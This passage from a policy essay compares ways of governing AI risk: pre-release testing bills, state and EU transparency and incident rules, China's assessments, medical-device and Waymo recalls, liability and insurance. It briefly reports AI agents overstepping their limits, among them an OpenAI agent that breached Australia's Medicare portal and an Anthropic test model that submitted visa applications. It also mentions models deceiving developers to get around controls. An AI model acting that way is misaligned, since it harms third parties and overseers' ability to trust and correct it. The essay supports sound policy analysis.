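SAFE AI goes furthest. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, to address the risk that a model does harm or is stolen while still inside the company. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so the owner of a database that an AI agent broke into could sue the agent's developer. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara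 Jacobs, also mentions civil penalties.

The emergency powers in SAFE AI would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. A developer that releases a model every four months would release four more before the standards applied. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. But a shorter one might not give CAISI enough time to develop the standards it would have to enforce.

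All three bills concern the most advanced models and the worst risks. They would do little for the hospital choosing between two AI scribes unless it could sue or the tests covered medical errors. Their focus on the worst risks fits the economic case for a veto, which is strongest where failures harm outsiders.

### Government testers or private ones

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September three senators were negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care for AI developers and let the government block certain unsafe models, subject to a challenge in court. The main dispute was over who should run the tests. Senator Amy Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

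The Foundation for American Innovation defends the private verifiers in FRONTIER on the grounds that each would build up a track record, and that the Commerce Department could take away the licence of any that did biased or shoddy work. But the foundation also expects developers to avoid slow or expensive verifiers, and thorough examinations are usually slow and expensive. If developers choose their verifiers, the verifiers may compete to be quick and cheap, restrained only by the threat of losing their licence. That threat works if the department can recognise shoddy work, for example by repeating some of the tests, as the engineers did at the polluting plants in Gujarat. The July version of FRONTIER had a weaker safeguard, a yearly report to Congress on how independent the verifiers were.

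In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) proposed a different arrangement for private testers, in which they would be truly independent monitors inside AI companies. He argued that only legislation could make every company accept them. Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR after a critical report, and legislation would at least stop developers from doing that.

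Government testing avoids the conflict of interest but needs staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a proposed framework, notes that a testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. It adds that with roughly five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. The number of teams needed may be manageable. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each release a significant new model every two months, and that one team needs six weeks to examine a model. The government would then need four teams, or seven if developers released updates monthly and each required a full examination. Finding people with the right skills may be harder than paying for them, since AI companies want to hire the same people.

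Developers are also trying to influence these choices. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now.

### State laws that require openness

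American states have taken a milder approach. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's summary, the bill would have required developers to assess risks and put reasonable safeguards in place before release, subject to outside audits. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting but disagreed with the bill's approach.

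A year later, California adopted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report on their assessments when they release a new model. New York and Illinois have since passed broadly similar laws, built around safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. None of these laws requires a regulator to approve a model before its release. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

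Requiring every large developer to publish a framework fixes one weakness of voluntary disclosure, because outsiders can compare the frameworks and notice when one is missing or vague. But each developer writes its own standard, and a promise to withhold any model that fails a particular test is much easier to break than a promise to "consider the results carefully". The law may therefore reward vague promises unless customers or investors penalise them.

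California's fines are at most $1 million per violation, which would not by itself deter the company in the earlier example that could save $10 million by skipping a test. The July version of FRONTIER allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, which could exceed that saving after ten days.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Whether states may go further has been one of the main disputes in Washington. Another federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, combined a voluntary testing programme with a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework proposed up to then, but thought the ban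 made it do more harm than good. The first version of FRONTIER would also have overridden closely related state laws. None of the three bills now before Congress would override stronger state laws.

When nobody knows which tests work, letting states add their own rules allows legislators to compare the results. But it also multiplies the cost of compliance, and a developer can't easily release different versions of a model in Illinois and Indiana.

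### Self-assessment in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act (2024) comes closer to compulsory testing of ordinary products. It covers AI systems in "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, whether or not the underlying model is among the most advanced. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against legal requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most of these systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

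| Type of system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| AI for hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies the EU's official technical standards, and otherwise an outside body |
| AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices | The outside body that checks the product |

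An AI scribe that only drafts notes may fall outside all three categories, depending on whether it counts as a medical device.

A provider of a high-risk system must also tell the businesses that use it how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured. Most American buyers cannot demand this much. But when the provider assesses itself, nobody independent has to confirm the figure before the sale. Epic could have met such a duty by honestly reporting the misleading accuracy figures for its first sepsis model. Outside assessors would not necessarily do better, because the manufacturer chooses and pays them, as PIP did for its breast implants.

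The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in FRONTIER. Developers of such models must evaluate them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and reduce the risks they find. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can have a model restricted or withdrawn, but developers do not need its permission before release. Developers report their results mainly to the Commission's AI Office, so customers may learn little from those results.

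The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Grennan and Town found that longer trials of stents bring almost no benefit if the tests reveal little, which is an argument for waiting until the standards can make the tests informative. But until the rules apply, buyers have to rely on whatever providers choose to show them. On either timetable, it is too early to tell whether the assessments prevent any harm.

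### Security assessments and filing in China

Since August 2023, China has required something like approval for generative AI services that are offered to the public and can influence opinion, a category that includes most chatbots. The company offering the service must carry out a security assessment and file it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Companies that use a model only internally are exempt, whereas SAFE AI would cover internal use.

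Guidelines from 2024 set out the test in unusual detail. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including political content, discrimination and breaches of commercial secrecy. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer.

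Anyone can read this standard, unlike the American framework, but a service that gave 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 would pass. Scribe B, with one wrong drug in 500 consultations, would easily meet a 90% standard. The provider can also write the questions and run the test itself, so it has the motive and the opportunity to make the test easy, although officials can ask the model their own questions.

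China's regulator had listed 302 filed services by the end of 2024, so the system can handle a large market without stopping it. But the lists are not evidence that it makes services safer, because they leave out the services that failed and how many errors the others made. Much of the test also concerns what the government wants people to read. The James Madison Institute, an American advocacy group, notes that the Chinese government can veto both AI products and what they may say, and warns that a White House with the power to vet models could demand similar concessions. That danger depends on how broad the standard is, because a regulator that may refuse a model only for helping people make weapons has less room for censorship than one that may refuse it for "harmful content".

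### Recalls of AI medical devices

AI medical devices have undergone compulsory review for long enough that researchers can count what went wrong afterwards. Nearly all reached the American market through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA can refuse clearance, but the route does not require a trial on patients. Some manufacturers test their devices clinically anyway, so researchers can compare those devices with the ones that were not clinically tested.

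*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA to the agency's recall records in November 2024. It used the FDA's public summaries to record whether each device had no reported clinical validation, validation on existing patient data, or a trial that followed new patients. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. The most common cause was errors in diagnosis or measurement, which led to 109 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices.

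Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of being recalled that validated devices had (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of manufacturer, the medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device before 2020. If 4% of validated devices were recalled, for example, about 10% of the others would be. Among devices with at least one recall, those without validation averaged 3.4 recalls, compared with 1.9 for those tested on existing data and 2.0 for those tested in a new trial. There is no sign in these last two averages that the more expensive kind of test worked better, although they cover only a few devices.

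The comparison cannot show that testing prevents recalls. Manufacturers that pay for optional tests may also design their products more carefully. Some devices without reported validation may have had tests that the public summaries left out. Recalls also depend on somebody noticing the defect, so a widely used device is more likely to be recalled than an equally faulty one that hardly anyone uses.

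This last problem could explain much of the study's largest difference. Companies listed on a stock exchange made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls and nearly 99% of the recalled units, and their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But listed companies probably sell more of each device and have larger departments for handling complaints, so some of the gap probably reflects better detection rather than worse products.

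Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not been through clinical trials. On its own, this is weak evidence that trials prevent recalls, because most AI devices have not been through trials either. If 90% of recalled devices and 90% of all devices had no trial, the recall rate would be the same with or without one. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

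*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) found a smaller and less certain difference. It followed 903 devices authorised between 1995 and August 2024. At any given time, devices with no information about clinical studies were an estimated 1.39 times as likely to be recalled as those with published studies. Because only 43 devices were recalled, the plausible range is wide, from 0.84 to 3.52, and the data are consistent with no difference or with one as large as Lee and colleagues found.

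Together, the two studies make it plausible that clinical testing would prevent some recalls, but they don't show how many, or whether preventing them would justify the delay. Lee and colleagues propose either requiring trials before release or granting temporary clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer produces confirming evidence. Temporary clearance would let patients use a promising device sooner and suits software that changes often, but it depends on the FDA being willing to withdraw a product that hospitals already rely on.

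Problems in use may be a better warning than missing studies. Ren and colleagues found that devices flagged by a post-release monitoring tool were about four times as likely to be recalled, though the range was very wide, from 1.01 to 13.1. Part of this link is unsurprising, because the reports that lead to a flag can also lead to a recall. Incorrect use of a device was associated with about three times the risk of recall, again with great uncertainty. A manufacturer's laboratory test might miss that kind of failure, because it depends on how hospital staff use the device. Repairs can also be slow once a defect is found. Of the 182 recalls that Lee and colleagues counted, 108 were still unresolved when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years.

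## Monitoring and liability after release

Use after release reveals faults that tests miss, although a recall comes too late for the people a defect has already harmed. A popular AI system handles more cases in a day, under real conditions, than most testers could run in a year, and customers benefit from the system while this evidence accumulates. Relying on the evidence makes sense if somebody notices the failures, reports them and can trace them to the product, and if its maker can then correct it before the harm grows large.

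Suppose an AI scribe handles 100,000 consultations a day and writes down the wrong drug in one out of 10,000. If each error does $3,500 of harm, as in the example of the two scribes, the fault costs $35,000 a day. The earlier three-month compulsory test cost society $32 million, mostly because of the delay. Even if that test were certain to find the fault, slow monitoring would be cheaper as long as the vendor corrected the scribe within about two and a half years. If nobody noticed the fault for five years, the errors would cost $64 million, twice as much as the test.

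### Side effects found after approval

Medicines go through far more testing than AI systems before sale, and they still need monitoring afterward. A side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000 has only a 26% chance of appearing in a trial in which 3,000 people take the drug, but it will affect about 100 people among a million users.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) covers all 222 new medicines the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. For 71 of them (32%), a new safety problem later led to a withdrawal, a boxed warning (the most prominent kind on an American drug label) or a public safety notice. The median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years.

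Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. Testing before approval seems to have kept out most drugs that were too dangerous to sell, while doctors seem to have learned from monitoring how to use the others more safely. But the count includes only the problems people found, so we can't tell how many remain hidden.

Safety events were 2.2 times as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on early evidence of a benefit, and 1.9 times as frequent among drugs it approved just before a deadline. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as others, perhaps because the evidence for them was unusually clear, so speed alone was not the problem. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%). This figure is not comparable with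 the 32% because the study also counted ordinary new warnings.

A 2007 law gave the FDA stronger powers to monitor medicines and to demand further studies after approval. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) compared drugs approved before and after the law took effect. Among drugs that needed a safety action within five years, the median time to that action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. This suggests that better monitoring finds problems sooner, although the difference in timing was not significant when all the drugs were included. Even 1.8 years is a long time in AI, where a developer may replace its model several times before the first warning.

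### Waymo's driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are unusually easy to monitor. The operator owns the cars, their sensors record what happened, and other road users notice a crash. American rules also require operators to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, also publishes how far its cars drive. By its own analysis, they covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles. The figure for human drivers in the same areas was 3.77, so Waymo's rate was 82% lower.

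Waymo has an interest in showing that its cars are safe, but the crash reports are public and others can check them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, examined the years 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. They had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that a person would normally have reported to the police, a category that includes injury crashes. The reduction in this broader category was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did slightly worse than people.

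The two analyses agree, which is good evidence that the cars are safer on city streets, although IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. No other operator publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. IIHS's president said current data collection was not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in April and May 2026 in which Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones. Some drove past ramp closure signs, and others drove between the cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, decided on 8 June to issue a recall, and had installed new software on every affected car by 29 June. Makers of AI medical devices are often much slower, and some of their recalls stay open for years.

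Waymo's fast repair did not solve the problem. On 5 November three of its cars drove into another construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets.

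Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One followed a collision and concerned police officers directing traffic by hand; Waymo had already finished the update for it. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*).

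An earlier repair may also have failed. In November 2025 Waymo updated its software because some cars had stopped for school buses and then driven on while children could still be crossing. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more incidents after the update that month. A year later, NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked, because most of the known violations came after it.

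Monitoring still did much of what its supporters hope for on the freeways. Waymo said nobody was injured in the construction-zone incidents in California, so the company and the regulator learned of a dangerous fault from near misses. California could also ban the one use that looked dangerous and let the cars keep operating in cities, which disrupts passengers far less than a general ban. The school bus incidents show that someone other than the manufacturer has to keep counting failures after a repair.

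### Slow disclosure by AI developers

When an AI agent enters a database without permission, it leaves no visible damage. The database's owner may not notice or may not know whose agent it was, while the developer holds the logs.

*Fortune* reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. Other developers can learn from these cases, but a careless reader would think better of a company that published nothing. OpenAI also chose which cases to publish and when. Nobody outside the company knows how many others there were or how many tasks its agents carried out, so the 19 cases don't give a failure rate the way Waymo's crashes and mileage do.

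In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to *Information Age*, the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. Until the government knew, it could not investigate what the agent had reached or warn anyone affected. Three months would have been a very long delay if the effects had been serious.

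American officials have also complained about such delays. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the leaders of President Trump's AI task force warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. One of its leaders is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and other problems. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, so for now companies would report mainly because of political pressure.

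The pressure to report failures has to outweigh a strong reason to keep quiet. Suppose a developer discovers a serious failure, and reporting it would cost $20 million in lost customers and legal claims. If the developer says nothing, there is a 5% chance that the failure comes out anyway and costs $60 million, so silence costs $3 million on average. A fine for concealment, charged only if the failure came out, would have to be more than $340 million to make reporting cheaper. California's AI law allows at most $1 million per violation.

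Making exposure more likely works better. If whistleblowers or outside auditors raised the chance to 40%, silence would cost $24 million on average, and the developer would do better to report the failure even without a fine. (This assumes that managers weigh the costs coolly. Some would report out of conscience, and others would persuade themselves that the problem was too small to mention.)

Customers may not look hard for failures either. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a vendor that decides how much to do to prevent harm and how open to make its system to inspection, and a customer that then decides how closely to monitor the system. When switching vendors would be expensive, the customer monitors little because it could do little with the evidence. The vendor therefore provides the documents it needs to win the contract and spends less on safety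 than would be best for society.

In one worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. When switching vendors is hard and there are no independent audits, the vendor's efforts reduce it to 37%. Easier switching lowers it to 27%, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. The figures depend on convenient assumptions, but the comparison shows why customers' freedom to switch may not be enough by itself.

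Incident reports help in this model because they give the regulator evidence that the vendor does not control. Reports from hospitals, victims and employees are therefore more valuable for this purpose than a vendor's reports on its own failures, even if many of them are mistaken.

### Incident rules in California and the European Union

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents, and the law protects certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

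The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified, since nobody reported an injury.

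*Trust but Verify*, whose lead writer was Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. It argues that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The law's narrow definition of a reportable incident makes this harder. Waymo's near misses revealed its freeway fault before anyone was hurt, but California would not require developers to report most comparable near misses with an advanced AI model.

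The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect data on how their products perform throughout their working lives and to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers normally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only ten for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include major damage to property or the environment and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. Businesses that use these systems must monitor them and tell the provider about problems.

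These duties belong to the part of the Act that the European Commission proposed to postpone. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Neither set of rules helps much when nobody recognises that an AI system caused the harm. If an AI scribe's error leads to the wrong treatment and the hospital blames the doctor, the company that supplied the scribe may never learn that it has something to report.

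### When waiting for evidence is too dangerous

Monitoring can limit the number of failures, but somebody still suffers the first one. Suppose a developer repairs every fault immediately after it first causes a failure. That first failure would still do $3,500 of harm if it were a wrong drug, or $10 billion if it were an attack on a power grid.

Slow harm can be as hard to deal with as sudden harm. If a million new people start using a product each month and its ill effects take two years to appear, 24 million people will have used it by the time the first users fall ill. Even if the developer withdraws the product that day, this will not help those who have already suffered lasting damage.

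A developer must also control a product to correct it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a developer can do when a released model proves dangerous: block some users, limit how often people use the model, remove features, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. These measures work only while people reach the model through the developer's own service. If the developer has published the weights, or a thief has stolen them, anyone with a copy can keep running the old version.

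Publishing a model's weights makes faults easier to find, because outsiders can test the model as much as they like, but nobody can take the copies back. That trade-off may be worthwhile when the fault is merely poor legal advice, but it is a bad one when the fault is an ability to help people make weapons, because discovering the fault also reveals it to everyone who has a copy.

Even developers that control access to their models may hesitate to restrict it. O'Brien and colleagues note that a shutdown can damage a company's reputation and finances, and that rivals may overtake a company that withdraws a model as a precaution. Customers may also have built the model into services they cannot easily stop. The paper recommends contracts that let developers restrict the model, along with backup arrangements for customers such as emergency services. A developer is more likely to act early if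 it can restrict one feature than if it can only shut the whole model down.

### Releasing a system in stages

A developer can also limit how many people face the first failures by starting with a small release. Suppose a model fails seriously once in 100,000 uses, and each user consults it 20 times a day. A release to 1,000 users would produce about six serious failures in the first month, compared with about 6,000 for a release to a million users.

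Six failures are enough to justify a pause if the developer sees them. If users recognise one failure in ten and report one in ten of those, there is a 94% chance that the developer will receive no reports that month, in which case it may go ahead with the full release. The developer therefore has to examine early users' session records itself, or let an outside evaluator do so, instead of waiting for complaints.

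Waymo expanded in stages. According to IIHS, its service opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, with limited operation in Austin from 2024. The company can also return to an earlier stage. After California's ban, it continued freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel.

Staged release works less well when the first users differ from later ones. A group of vetted companies will probably not try to defraud pensioners with a new model, so such misuse appears only after a wider release. Limiting the number of users also does not limit how much harm each one can do. If one user with one agent could bring down a hospital's network, the developer has to test for that ability before the first stage begins.

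### Choosing between liability and regulation

Liability also takes effect after release, but the prospect of paying damages can make a developer careful beforehand. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell names four factors that determine whether liability or safety regulation works better: what regulators and private parties each know about the risks, whether the injurer can pay, whether it may escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

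The case for liability is stronger when companies understand the risks and possible precautions better than a regulator does, because a company that must pay for harm can choose the cheapest way to prevent it. This applies to most everyday AI errors, since a vendor knows its software and a hospital knows its wards better than a regulator does. It applies much less to weapons, because governments hold secret information about them that AI developers lack. A regulator that receives reports from every developer may also spot a pattern that no single company could.

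The case for regulation is stronger when the harm could exceed the developer's ability to pay. A large developer could compensate every patient injured by a faulty AI scribe, but a start-up might go bankrupt after a few claims, and no developer could pay for the harm from a pandemic caused by its system.

The greatest weakness of liability for ordinary AI errors is probably that those responsible may never be sued. In the example of the two scribes, a hospital that paid no damages gained $52,500 a year by buying the less accurate product, while its patients lost $285,000. If only one patient in 20 recovers the loss, the hospital pays $14,250 in damages and still gains $38,250. Patients would have to recover more than 18% of their losses before the hospital had a financial reason to choose the more accurate scribe. Many patients would never discover the error, and few lawyers would take a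 case worth $3,000.

Liability is often cheaper to administer than mandatory testing, because courts become involved only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to examine safe products as well as dangerous ones. Suppose 10,000 AI products are on sale. Examining each of them at $50,000 would cost $500 million, while 200 lawsuits at $500,000 each would cost $100 million. This advantage largely disappears for the most advanced models, because a regulator would have only a few developers to inspect.

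The table applies the conditions to three kinds of harm.

| Condition | A scribe's wrong drug | An agent's break-in to a stranger's database | A model's help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Liability | Mostly liability | Regulation |
| Ability to pay | Liability, if the vendor is large | Usually liability | Regulation |
| Chance of escaping suit | Regulation | Regulation | Regulation |
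| Administrative cost | Liability | Unclear | Regulation |

Shavell concluded that the best policy often uses both liability and regulation, because neither is reliable on all four counts. Economic models of testing and liability also support combining them. The case for a regulator's veto is strongest for the harm in the last column, where every condition favours regulation. For the first two kinds of harm, a government could instead make it harder to escape a lawsuit.

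The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets people injured by defective products, including software, claim compensation without proving that the producer was at fault. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. These rules can help only if the injured person suspects that the software caused the harm.

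### Who should pay for an AI system's mistake

When an AI scribe puts the wrong drug in a medical note, the hospital could have prevented the error by checking the note, and the vendor could have prevented it by building a more accurate scribe. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models this problem with a professional who decides whether to act on an AI system's advice and whether to make the effort to check it.

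If the professional is liable for harm to others, he has the right incentive to check. But he cannot see how much the developer spent on accuracy, so the developer has little reason to spend anything. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the professional checks less because the developer will pay for mistakes. In the model, making the professional liable is better only when getting him to check is essential, and making the developer liable is better once AI systems are accurate enough to work without checks.

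De Chiara and colleagues find, however, that better technology can lead people to stop checking its advice while checks are still worthwhile. A law could hold the developer liable only if the professional had checked the advice, but a court would then need proof of the check. Ontario's AI scribes did not require doctors to confirm that they had reviewed a note. A record of each review would make such a rule easier to apply, though a doctor in a hurry can confirm a note without reading it.

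### When insurers make developers safer

Companies usually insure themselves against claims, which may make them less careful because the insurer bears the loss. Insurers can counteract this by charging risky customers more, inspecting them, refusing to cover them, or leaving them to pay part of each claim. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when these efforts reduce harm by more than the insurance increases it.

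Trout finds that insurers can achieve the most where other incentives are weakest, particularly with catastrophic accidents that hurt people outside the market. Companies may be unable to pay for such accidents, and founders tend to be too optimistic about them. For small risks and harm to customers, the market already gives companies more reason to be careful, so insurers have less to add.

The company in the earlier example, worth $500 million, skipped a $10 million test despite the resulting 1% chance of a $10 billion accident, because it could not lose more than it was worth. If the law required it to insure the full $10 billion, an insurer would have to charge about $100 million to cover the risk from the missing test, much more than the test itself would cost.

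Liability insurance encourages testing only if the insurer can tell whether the company ran the test and whether the test was any good. If it cannot, it has to charge the same premium either way. The company then saves $10 million by skipping the test, and because it is insured, it no longer even has to worry about losing everything in an accident.

Competition between insurers can also weaken their scrutiny. Trout cites cases in which insurers charged too little to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. He proposes a narrow legal requirement for the major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they own together. Each developer would then share the others' losses and have a reason to insist on careful inspections. A developer could not satisfy the requirement with an insurer that it alone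 owned, because it would then be insuring itself. Trout does not expect a jointly owned insurer to emerge without government action.

Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and his proposal would presumably be good for its business, although the company did not fund the research. Setting the premiums is a harder problem, because car insurers can use data from millions of past accidents, but an insurer of AI catastrophes would have no such record. If it estimated the chance of an accident at 0.1% when it was really 1%, it would charge a tenth of the right premium, $10 million in the example, and the insured company would save nothing by running the test.
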